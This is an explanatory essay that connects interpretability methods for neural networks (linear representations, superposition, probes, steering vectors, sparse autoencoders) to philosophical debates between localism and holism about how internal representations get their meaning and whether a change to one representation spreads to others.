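# How localised the meanings of a neural network's internal representations are

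## Internal representations, their meanings, and what it is for a change to spread

Researchers commonly describe the states inside a trained neural network as representations. They might say that one pattern of activity stands for dogs, another for the French language, and another for a request that the model should refuse. Developers often change trained networks by training them further, editing single facts or removing components. The question of how localised the meanings are is whether changing one representation in these ways also changes what the others stand for. Experiments answer part of this question, but the rest depends on what gives a representation its meaning, which philosophers of language and mind have disputed for decades.

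### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. During training, an algorithm computes how far the network's output for an example is from the desired one, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights are fixed, but the neurons' outputs, called activations, vary with the input.

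An engineer can therefore change an activation, which affects a single run, or a weight, which affects every later run that uses it. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller and more specific dataset, usually changes very many weights, each by a little.

The assistants that most people know, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on transformers, networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, transformers suit analysis because their layers communicate by addition. For each token there is a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds its own output to it:

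$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between tokens, and the $\mathrm{MLP}$, a small network inside the layer, transforms the information at each token separately. All later layers receive what one layer adds as part of their input. A reader of a representation is a later component that takes it as input and acts on it. A vector written early in the network may have many readers, so a change in one place is likely to have effects elsewhere. It is harder to tell whether those effects include changes of meaning.

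### Why a representation is usually a direction

The activations of a layer with $d$ neurons form a list of $d$ numbers, in other words a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, the activation space. The simplest guess would be that each neuron stands for one thing. Some neurons do behave that way. Many others respond to several things that have nothing to do with one another, which researchers call polysemanticity, and this has pushed the field towards directions in activation space: fixed proportions of activity across many neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of such directions,

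$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly the input $x$ exhibits it. In the example that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses, an input about the Matterhorn would produce a vector that reaches far along the directions for "peak", "pyramid" and "symmetry", and possibly along one for "Matterhorn" itself.

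The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king", minus that for "man", plus that for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) generated images of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together, and passed all three through a vision model. The vectors for the first two images added up to roughly the vector for the third. The effect was statistically significant over ten further examples, and it vanished when they added the raw pixels instead of the model's activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect this. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying by weights and adding, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, whereas a more complicated code would take several layers to decode.

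*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects exceptions to the hypothesis. In two language models the days of the week lie on a circle, and one recurrent network stores a token's position in something like the rings of an onion. Even the word-vector arithmetic worked inconsistently. With one set of vectors, it gave the right answer for 75% of analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only when it concerns one feature, at one layer of one model, on one dataset. That seems right, and evidence about change calls for similar caution, because a result about how one direction behaves under fine-tuning may not hold for neighbouring directions.

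### More directions than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can use these to store more than $d$ concepts if few are present at once, which researchers call superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed opposite ways. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

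The price is interference: a strong signal along one direction looks like a weak signal along its neighbours. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much of it a layer can bear. They give each feature $j$ a representation vector $a_j$, which the network adds to the activations when the feature is present, and a probe vector $b_j$, which serves to read the feature back. If $z_j$ is the true strength of feature $j$, the reading for feature $i$ comes out as

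$$\hat z_i = \sum_j z_j \,\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$$

Accurate readings require $\langle b_i, a_i\rangle$ to be close to 1 and every other $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ to be close to 0. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are present at a time, a number of neurons proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Non-linear methods of reading would need only about $k \log (m/k)$ neurons, so a layer can hold features that no linear probe could recover.

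The formula implies that changing the direction for one concept can disrupt the reading of another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer of two neurons represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). The probe vector (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly, because its product with the cat direction is 1 and its product with the happy direction is 0. Now suppose further training moves only the happy direction, to (0.8, 0.6). The old cat probe then gives 0.35 on a happy text with no cat in it, even though the cat direction has not moved. Any part of the network that reads "cat" with the same weights as the probe would make the same error.

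It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis in these models. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Reading a direction and moving it

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off the activations. The researcher gathers activations for inputs with known labels (French or English, say) and fits a vector whose product with the activations predicts the label. A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of label. Lee and colleagues describe a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for whether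 the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The activations encoded the board in terms of whose piece was on each square, which the researchers had not thought of at first.

A successful probe shows that the information is available. It does not show that the rest of the network does anything with it, and for that one has to intervene. The usual intervention is a steering vector, a direction that the researcher adds to the activations during a run:

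$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha v$$

A common way to obtain $v$ is to take the activations for inputs with some property and subtract the activations for inputs without it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes this method for pairs of inputs that differ in a single concept. If the output shifts towards the property as $\alpha$ grows, some later part of the network responds to that direction.

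Probes and steering vectors both need a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without one. It is a second, much simpler network, and its task is to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to a small language model, and research groups have since released autoencoders for many larger ones. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ of length $n$ into a list $f(x)$ of length $m$, where $m$ is much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

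$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$ and $b$ are the autoencoder's own weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function such as the ReLU. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. Each entry of $f(x)$ gives the strength of one direction on this input. A dictionary entry, with its level of activity on a given input, is a latent. Training minimises

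$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity among the latents, so that most stay at zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The variant used by He and colleagues counts the active latents directly. Their dictionaries for a small Qwen model have about 16,000 or 65,000 entries, and they aimed to have 80 or 160 active at a time.

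A latent has no name when training ends. Researchers name it by looking at the inputs on which it is most active, and they can test the name by steering. He et al. paired a harmful request with a refusal, recorded how strongly each latent was active on the refusal's tokens, and then used some of the active latents to steer the model towards refusing.

Barez and colleagues describe several well-known faults of sparse autoencoders. In a poorly tuned one, 10 to 50% of the dictionary's latents may never activate. A latent for a general concept may fail to activate on certain inputs because a more specific latent has absorbed its direction. Retraining from a different random start can produce a different dictionary. Anyone arguing that a changed latent shows a changed meaning has to rule out these faults first.

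### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" has so far had two meanings. In Garg and colleagues' mathematics, a feature is a function of the text alone, such as whether the text is about dogs. For Barez and colleagues, a feature is a geometric structure in a model's activation space, and it corresponds to what they call a "concept". The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* identifies both uses within single papers. In a 2020 article on circuits in vision models, Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network. They also wrote of neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", which places features in the image. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but they also call curve detectors, which are neurons, a feature.

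As a remedy, the post proposes a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what it stands for. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) builds this distinction into its formulas. It states the linear representation hypothesis at a "concept level", with a list of concepts, and again at a "vector level", with one vector per concept and a sum.

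If "feature" refers to both a vehicle and its content, the sentence "fine-tuning changed this feature" could mean that a direction turned or that it came to stand for something else. The first can happen throughout a network without the second. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so one can rotate every vector in it, and rotate the weights of all the components that read from it or write to it to match, without changing the network's output on any input. This moves every vehicle, but it would be odd to say that it changes any content.

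### Local codes and local meanings

An older debate in neuroscience and AI uses "local" in a potentially confusing sense, to describe coding in which a single neuron encodes a concept. The extreme version is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's own grandmother. In distributed coding, a pattern across many neurons encodes the concept. The evidence from artificial networks favours distributed codes. In *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), 560 participants looked at images that strongly activated either a single neuron of a vision network or a direction spread over many neurons, and had to pick out another image of the same sort. They found the distributed directions easier to make sense of, especially in the deepest layers. The network's decisions also depended more on those directions than on individual neurons.

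Localism about meaning concerns the content of representations, not the vehicles that carry it. It holds that each representation's meaning is fixed independently of what the others mean. A direction spread over four thousand neurons can have a local meaning, for example if it stands for dogs simply because dogs activate it. Conversely, a network could give every concept its own neuron while each neuron's meaning depended on its connections to all the rest. So the discovery that codes are distributed is not evidence for holism about meaning.

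A similar caution applies to what Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, which means that a feature's meaning does not depend on the value of other features. A feature's "value" is how strongly it is present in a given input. A holist can agree that "cat" means the same in happy texts and sad ones, but denies that "cat" would keep its meaning if "happy" came to mean something else.

Philosophers developed three positions on how the meanings of words depend on one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the standard definitions. Localism, which philosophers call atomism, is the view that each word's meaning is independent of every other word's. Molecularism is the view that a word's meaning depends on the meanings of a comparatively small set of other words. For example, if the meaning of "kill" depends on those of "cause" and "die", then changing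 the meaning of "die" changes the meaning of "kill" but not that of "teapot". Meaning holism is the view that the meanings of all the words in a language are interdependent, so changing one changes all the others.

The determinants of meaning are the facts that fix what a word means, perhaps how people use it or what causes them to say it. These facts can be interconnected across a whole language without the meanings all changing together, because different sets of facts may fix the same meaning, much as different vote tallies can elect the same candidate. Holism also requires that every change in the determinants change the meaning. This requirement matters for networks because almost any fine-tuning alters some facts about how almost any direction behaves. If those facts are determinants of meaning, the requirement implies that almost any fine-tuning changes what almost every direction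 means.

Applying these views about words to directions in a network's activation space takes some care. People use words and can correct each other about them, but the "use" of a direction can only be what the network's other components do with it.

### Three things that can spread

When someone changes one part of a network, three different things may happen to the rest, and the literature on fine-tuning and editing does not always distinguish between them.

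After training or an edit, other directions may become more or less active on the same inputs. The model's answers may also change on inputs that the training or edit did not target, which is called spillover. Researchers observe these changes by running the old and new models on the same inputs and comparing their activity and answers.

A probe fitted before the change may become less accurate, and a steering vector fitted before it may change the output in a different way. A researcher can observe this directly, and can also train a new probe on the changed model. If the new probe succeeds where the old one fails, the information is still in the model, but in a different position. In the rotated network, for example, probes fitted before the rotation no longer work, even though the network behaves exactly as it did.

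The content of a direction may also change, so that it stands for something different. Comparing outputs or probe accuracies is not enough to measure this. Suppose a direction in a model's tenth layer is active on questions about medicine, and the later layers use it to produce detailed answers. A developer freezes the first ten layers and retrains the rest until the model answers the same questions only with advice to see a doctor. The direction is still active on exactly the same inputs, and an old probe at that layer reads it as well as before. Someone who thinks a representation means what it tracks will say that its content is the same and only the later layers have changed, while someone who thinks its meaning is determined by its place in the whole network will say that its content has changed. They can disagree about this even if they agree on every activation, weight and output of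 both models.

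## The localist view: a representation means what it tracks

A localist about meaning would say the direction in the medical example kept its content, because the same questions still activated it. Localists hold that a representation stands for dogs because of some connection between it and dogs, which we can describe without mentioning what any other representation stands for. Most think the connection is causal.

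### Meaning from causes

Causal theories replaced the older idea that a representation resembles what it stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts an example from Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper helped start the current debate. A photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin Trudy equally well, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. People already treat some causal connections as a kind of meaning when they say that smoke means fire, or that twelve rings in a stump mean the tree lived for twelve years.

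This approach explains meaning by facts that do not involve meaning. It also lets a child and a vet both think about dogs while believing very different things about them, because dogs cause the relevant state in both. Linguistics offers some support too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on holism reports the argument that theories tying the word "dog" to the set of dogs have been more productive than theories tying it to a set of inferences. If "dog" is tied to the set of dogs, its meaning does not change when the meaning of "teapot" does. Jerry Fodor, one of localism's most determined defenders, also opposed holism because he thought it threatened the laws of psychology and opened the way to relativism, according to Jacob (2020) in *Coping with informational atomism*.

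Backward-looking causal theories, which draw on Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, trace a word's meaning to its origin. Someone once pointed at a cat and called it a cat, and today's use of the word goes back to that occasion through a chain of speakers. "Teapot" has a separate chain, so each word could keep its meaning however the other changed. This independence proved hard to maintain, partly because words drift from their origins ("Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland). Also, the first animal called a cat was a mammal and a pet too, so the speaker must have had some idea of what sort of thing the word would cover. The meaning of "cat" then depends on a few other meanings, a view called molecularism.

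A backward-looking theorist could treat a network's training history as the counterpart of a naming ceremony and say that a direction stands for whatever in the training data caused it to form. Oddly, the direction would then keep its content after fine-tuning even if quite different inputs now activated it, because fine-tuning cannot change what caused it to form. The theorist could avoid this result by counting fine-tuning as a new origin.

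Forward-looking theories consider what activates the representation now, or would activate it. Fred Dretske built one on the idea of information. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it, a signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{while} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, there is certain to be some.

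Dretske demands certainty partly because a lower threshold would let a signal carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that an animal is a cat and 0.91 probable that it is asleep, while the probability that it is a sleeping cat fell below 0.9. Information should also survive copying, which Dretske calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With a threshold below 1, a long chain of signals, such as a network with dozens of layers, could lose the information even if every link met the threshold. Very few neurons could meet Dretske's standard if every conceivable input counted. He answers that people calculate these probabilities against a stable background, which he calls channel conditions. People reading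 a voltmeter, for example, take it for granted that its spring has not lost its stiffness.

The definition mentions no other representation, except perhaps through $k$, what the receiver already knows. A chess player who learns that the opponent's knight is not on one square may also learn which square it is on, but only if the player already knows that other pieces occupy the alternatives. Dretske thinks this dependence does not harm the theory, because one can apply the same definition to what the receiver already knows.

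Information in this sense is not enough for meaning, because it cannot be false the way a thought can. It also does not single out one meaning, since anything that carries the information that a shape is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle.

### Cats, and foxes at dusk

Suppose a neuron in an image network fires on photographs of cats and on some photographs of foxes at dusk. It may represent cats, in which case it misrepresents the foxes. But foxes at dusk also cause it to fire, so it may instead represent "cat or fox at dusk", and every firing is correct. If a theory always allows the second reading, then under that theory no representation is ever wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Fodor gave its best-known formulation in 1984.

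The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other unwanted causes besides foxes. A microelectrode in the right place could trigger a person's dog representation when no dog is present, much as a steering vector can activate a direction in a network. The steps between the dog and the representation, such as the image on the retina, are also causes. These intermediate causes pose an acute problem in the case of a language model that takes in only text, because dogs affect it only through tokens that people have written. A causal theorist has to explain why a direction in such a model stands for dogs and not for passages about dogs.

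Dretske's solution to the problem of error is that a representation gets its content during learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, correcting mistakes, until something in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child then sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure is active, and it misrepresents the aeroplane. Dretske also considers why a child who has learned "water" has not learned "contains oxygen", since all water contains oxygen. To tell the two apart, one can test the child on rust and air, which also contain oxygen. Researchers can test a network in the same way, with furry animals that are not cats. But this kind of test also reveals that the neuron responds to foxes at dusk, which is a problem for the theory.

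Fodor objected that there is no principled line between when a creature is learning and when it has learned. This seems less of a problem for a network, because its training has a last step. But fine-tuning is more training, so a theorist who relies on the learning period has to decide whether it counts. Fodor also objected that the learning period leaves out cases that could have come up but didn't. If a fox at dusk had appeared just before training ended, the neuron would have fired, so one can equally say that training produced a detector of cats or foxes at dusk. The reply that the teacher would have corrected this mistake explains the neuron's content by the teacher's intentions, which already have content. In an image classifier, people's labels reflect such intentions. But a language model is initially trained mostly to predict the next token, and no one tells it which passages are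 about cats. Its "cat" direction can be corrected only through prediction errors, and some confusions between cats and foxes may affect the predictions too little for training to remove them.

Other theorists hold that a representation means only what causes it under optimal conditions. In good light and at close range, the neuron fires on cats and not on foxes, so it means "cat". Fodor asked why it should not then mean "cat in good light at close range". Even if it does mean "cat" by day, its meaning might vary with conditions, so that it means "cat or fox" at dusk. Defining a network's optimal conditions as inputs like those in its training data would not rule out poor conditions, because training sets include plenty of dark and blurry photographs. Excluding the photographs on which the neuron confuses foxes with cats would assume that it means "cat".

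Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. Foxes activate the neuron only because cats do, since the network mistakes foxes for cats, whereas cats would activate it whether or not foxes did. In this theory a representation means "cat" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law, of the rough kind that geology or biology has, that cats activate it.
2. Whatever else activates it does so only because cats do, and cats do not activate it because of these other things.
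3. This dependence holds at the present moment and is not just a matter of history.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell came to cause salivation only because food already did, but salivation does not mean "food".

The Gifford lecture *A Theory of Reference* questions whether the dependence is one-way. Fodor needs it to be true that if cats did not prompt people to say "cat", pictures of cats would not either, and false that if pictures did not, cats would not. But if pictures of cats stopped prompting the word, the reason might be that most people no longer knew what cats looked like, and then cats themselves would seldom prompt it. The lecture accepts that Fodor could avoid this problem by requiring only that cats sometimes prompt the word, but argues that the same problem arises with "soldier". If people who pretended to be soldiers never prompted the word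 "soldier", the likeliest explanation is that the word had come to mean something else, in which case real soldiers would not prompt it either.

In a neural network, an engineer can make the change that philosophers have to imagine. The engineer could retrain the neuron until it ignored cats, check whether it still fired on foxes at dusk, then restore the original network and try the reverse. The result would depend on the method. Cutting the connections that respond to pointed ears and whiskers would probably remove the response to both animals, while adding an inhibitory connection from a more accurate cat detector might remove only the response to cats. Defenders of the theory need a reason to prefer one of these interventions, and they cannot appeal to what the neuron means, because that is what the theory is supposed to explain.

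The encyclopedia describes further difficulties. Microelectrodes would activate a brain state whether or not dogs did, which breaks the second condition. Steering vectors do the same in a network. The condition also seems to imply that the "dog" representation means the image of a dog on the retina rather than the animal. If dogs came to look different, they would no longer produce the old image, but that image would still activate the representation.

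Some objections are to localism itself. In the lecture's example, the word "superbillionaire" refers to people with at least a hundred billion dollars, even if nobody who uses the word knows that such a person exists. Fodor could restrict his theory to words without definitions, but finding out which words have definitions requires interpreting the language first, and the theory was supposed to fix the meaning of a single word without doing that. *Dispositions Indisposed* (2000) argues that Fodor can derive the right meanings from what would activate a representation only if he also considers the contents of the person's other mental states at the time, which would mean giving up localism. Robert Cummins similarly argued that recognising dogs requires knowing that they have tails and fur, which requires representations of tails and fur.

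A localist has a fairly good reply to Cummins, at least for networks. Early-layer directions for fur and tails may be part of how dogs activate the "dog" direction, but their contents need not help fix its content, because a different set of early directions could have connected it to dogs just as well. The objection in *Dispositions Indisposed* is harder to answer. If foxes activate the "cat" direction only in a context that has led the network to expect cats, it is difficult to call this a mistake about cats without saying what the network's other states represent.

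### How researchers label directions

None of these solutions is generally accepted, and interpretability researchers often work without one. When they label a latent "Arabic text" after the inputs that activate it most, they apply a simple causal theory of content and use their own judgement to handle the disjunction problem.

In Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, also covered by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a representation stands for the kind whose members activate it at the highest rate. The theory applies only to natural kinds, such as animals and minerals. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 passages about domestic cats and all 10 passages about lynxes activate a latent. Someone who sampled the 410 active passages would see cats almost every time and label the latent "cat". Rupert's rule gives "lynx", since the activation rate is 100% for lynxes and 40% for cats. Because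 the rule uses rates, it is less sensitive to how many texts of each kind the researcher collected.

Labelling of this kind also assumes that each latent has one meaning, which someone can state without knowing what the rest of the network does. Around 2024, much of the work on sparse autoencoders relied on a stronger assumption, which its critics call the strong feature hypothesis. In this view, everything a network computes with is a direction with a single meaning that people can understand, so a large enough dictionary would completely describe the network. Elhage and colleagues had raised the prospect of making models safe by checking every feature in them.

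One problem for this hypothesis is deciding what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" could be one concept or a compound of many breeds. A model might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes, but a large enough autoencoder could learn nine latents, one for each combination. An even larger one could learn a latent for every example in its data, which would explain nothing.

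Other cases count against localism more directly. Programs often contain a counter that records how many times a step has been repeated. If a network had a direction for such a counter, nobody could work out its meaning from the texts that activate it, because that meaning lies in its role in the procedure. A less hypothetical example comes from small language models, where some latents help match a verb to a singular or plural noun across a relative clause, but the texts that activate them most strongly suggest something narrower. A critic can say that these latents represent grammatical number in that part of the network, even if they are labelled differently.

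Critics also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can have knowledge without representing it in any particular place. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched two hundred moves ahead and the first came out better on average, even though no internal state represents that reason. If every ability required an explicit representation, the ability to use that representation would require another, and so on without end. This argument counts against the strong feature hypothesis but not against localism, which concerns what gives a representation its meaning when one exists.

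Some researchers have replied that existing methods cannot determine whether a network has something other than directions or has directions that people fail to understand. Critics answer that one could look for a structure that has an identifiable function but is not a single direction, and the circular arrangement of the days of the week is a plausible example. Supporters can still point to directions that control behaviour, such as those for refusal. But if there were one true set of features, sufficiently large autoencoders should converge on it, and critics note that researchers have not found this even in toy models. The strong hypothesis has since lost much of its support, and many researchers now treat autoencoders as tools for exploration. The claim that many directions have an intelligible meaning is much better supported.

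### What localism predicts about a changed network

According to a forward-looking localist, a direction keeps its meaning after a change elsewhere in the network if the same things still activate it. In a transformer, a direction's activation depends only on the input and the weights that come before it. Retraining the later layers therefore cannot change the direction's response to a given text, or its meaning, however differently those layers now use it. The retrained model may write different text, which becomes part of its input, but the direction would have responded to that text in the same way before the retraining. Changes to earlier layers can change the direction's meaning, because they can make it respond to new things or stop responding to old ones.

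Fine-tuning usually changes both earlier and later layers, and the set of inputs that activate a neuron is unlikely to stay exactly the same. This gives the disjunction problem practical consequences. Suppose that after fine-tuning the cat neuron also fires on foxes in broad daylight. If the original training fixes its content, it still means "cat" and is now wrong more often. On the theory of optimal conditions, its meaning has widened, since it fires on foxes even in good light. Under Rupert's rule, it means "cat" as long as cats activate it at a higher rate than foxes do. Two localists could therefore disagree, from the same measurements, about whether fine-tuning had changed the neuron's meaning, without either of them accepting any part of holism.

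### "Unless", and directions that act on outputs

Causal theories work best for words like "cat" and "red". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "unless", "of", "big" and "quickly" are not easily explained in the same way. For example, there is nothing to point at when one says "unless". Logical and mathematical symbols pose a similar problem, because negation and addition are abstract and do not cause anything. Causal theorists usually respond that their conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary, and that such words may get their meaning another way, perhaps from the inferences people make with them. A localist who accepts this has to explain which words are exceptions. If no principled line separates logical words from the rest, it is unclear why inferences should contribute to the meaning of "unless" but not to that of "cat".

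In a language model, "unless" is a token in the input, and a direction can track it as reliably as any other token. This seems to give the localist an answer, but detecting the word is different from grasping the condition it expresses. And if the localist says that this direction stands for a word, consistency suggests that the "cat" direction also stands for words, which again raises the problem of whether a direction represents dogs or passages about dogs.

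Some directions matter mainly for their effect on the output. Suppose a direction makes the model more likely to refuse. If only harmful requests activate it, the localist can say that it stands for harmful requests. But it may also be active on requests for medical advice, questions about private individuals and garbled prompts, which may have nothing in common except that the model is about to refuse them. In that case, "refuse" describes what the direction stands for better than a list of the inputs does.

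A localist could accept that label by letting a direction's effects, as well as its causes, fix its content. "Refuse" would then stand for refusals because it produces them, and its content would still not depend on the contents of other directions. But the localist would lose the guarantee that retraining the later layers leaves every meaning unchanged, because those layers determine what the direction produces. The localist would also need a reason for classifying "cat" by its causes and "refuse" by its effects, since nearly every direction in a network has both. Even this extended theory does little to explain the content of a counter, because a counter's causes and effects may make sense only in terms of the procedure it belongs to.

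## The holist view: a representation means what its place in the whole makes it mean

A holist would say that every direction in a network is like the counter, whose meaning lies in its role in a procedure. On this view, what the "cat" or "dog" direction stands for depends on its connections to all the other representations.

### From evidence to inference

Holism about meaning grew out of the idea that evidence tests groups of statements together. Suppose a thermometer in boiling water reads 90 °C. A chemist could conclude that water boils at 90 °C, but also that the thermometer is faulty, that the air pressure is low or that the liquid is not pure water. The reading conflicts with a group of statements, and the chemist has to decide which to give up. The American philosopher W. V. Quine, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), extended this idea to everything people believe. He compared human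 knowledge to a field of force that meets experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with the field, people have to revise something inside it, and revising one statement means revising others logically connected to it. They can keep any statement if they change enough of the others, and no statement is immune to revision. Quine's example was the logical law that either a statement or its negation is true, which some people had proposed revising to simplify quantum mechanics.

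This becomes a theory of meaning if we add the verification theory, which says that a statement's meaning is the method of confirming or disconfirming it. If people cannot test statements individually, then statements do not have individual meanings. Quine concluded that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". A year earlier, Carl Hempel had tied the meaning of a statement to "the totality of its logical relationships to all other statements", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Quine later called his own wording "needlessly strong", but Verhaegh argues in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* that he never changed his mind.

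The argument from evidence depends on the verification theory, but holists have another argument, which starts from how people learn. Block observes in *Holism, Mental and Semantic* that physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them. They can't learn these terms from definitions in words they already know, because there are no such definitions. Historians face something similar when they study eighteenth-century chemists, who explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. No modern term plays the part that "principle" played in those chemists' theory. As Block (1997) points out in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, a historian has to learn roughly how the chemists used their terms in order to understand them.

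If people learn a term by learning how to reason with it, perhaps its meaning is its role in reasoning. Wilfrid Sellars developed this idea in the 1950s, influenced partly by Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word is its use. Gilbert Harman, Hartry Field, Ned Block and Robert Brandom later developed their own versions. Philosophers call these theories inferential role or conceptual role theories. They apply to states inside a brain or a computer as well as to spoken and written words.

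Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, explains what a conceptual role is with the help of herring. Herring have all kinds of causes and effects, and their culinary role is the part of these that involves human dining. In the same way, the conceptual role of a mental symbol is the part of its causes and effects that involves inference, decision and the like. For example, a symbol means "if … then" when it behaves as follows in the thought "if Felix is a cat, then Felix is an animal":

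- Together with "Felix is a cat", the thought tends to produce "Felix is an animal".
- Together with "Felix is not an animal", it tends to produce "Felix is not a cat".
- When the question is whether Felix is an animal, it tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat".

This account succeeds where causal theories have trouble, since there is nothing in the world for "if … then" to track.

Field gave the idea a mathematical form. Two sentences $A$ and $B$ have the same role for a person if

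$$P(A \mid C) = P(B \mid C) \quad \text{for every other sentence } C$$

where $P$ measures how strongly the person believes something. In other words, whatever else the person came to accept would affect $A$ and $B$ equally. As Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, remarks, the word "every" is what makes this holistic.

In a network, the role of a direction would include what activates it, which later directions it strengthens or suppresses, and how it affects the output. But not all of its effects can count as part of that role. It would be odd, for example, to call interference between "happy" and "cat" an inference from one to the other. A holist has to separate inferences from such side effects without relying on what the directions mean, since the inferences are supposed to explain the meanings. This looks difficult in a network that packs many features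 into few dimensions, because useful connections and interference pass through the same weights.

### The argument in three steps

Most arguments for holism about inferential roles rely on the following reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

1. Some of an expression's inferential properties are part of its meaning.
2. If some of them are part of its meaning, all of them are.
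3. So all of its inferential properties are part of its meaning.

Localists deny the first premise. Molecularists accept it but deny the second, because they think that only a few inferences count.

The first premise is easiest to support with logical words. It is hard to see what someone could mean by "and" if they never inferred "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet". Names also support the premise. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman orator, so a theory on which names mean only what they refer to gives them the same meaning. But someone can believe that Cicero made speeches without believing that Tully did, and will answer questions about the two differently. The names' different inferential roles explain this. A localist can reply that the person has two vehicles with the same content, and that the difference in behaviour comes from the vehicles. This reply is reasonable, but it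 means that content alone no longer explains what people do.

The case for the second premise is that nobody has found a good way to separate the inferences that determine a word's meaning from those that don't. Suppose one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another does not. Most people would say that the two disagree about tigers but mean the same thing by the word. If they disagreed about whether tigers are animals, we would be more inclined to say that they meant different things. Traditionally, "tigers are animals" is called analytic, or true purely because of what its words mean, while "tigers are dangerous" is called synthetic, because its truth also depends on the world. Quine argued that no one had explained this distinction, because every explanation used some other term that was just as unclear.

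Block adds that there are too few analytic truths to fix the meanings of words. Cats are animals and grown-up kittens, and dogs are animals and grown-up puppies. Apart from the particular words, these two sets of truths have the same structure, so they cannot explain why "cat" and "dog" differ in meaning. Distinguishing them requires facts such as that dogs bark, which nobody considers analytic.

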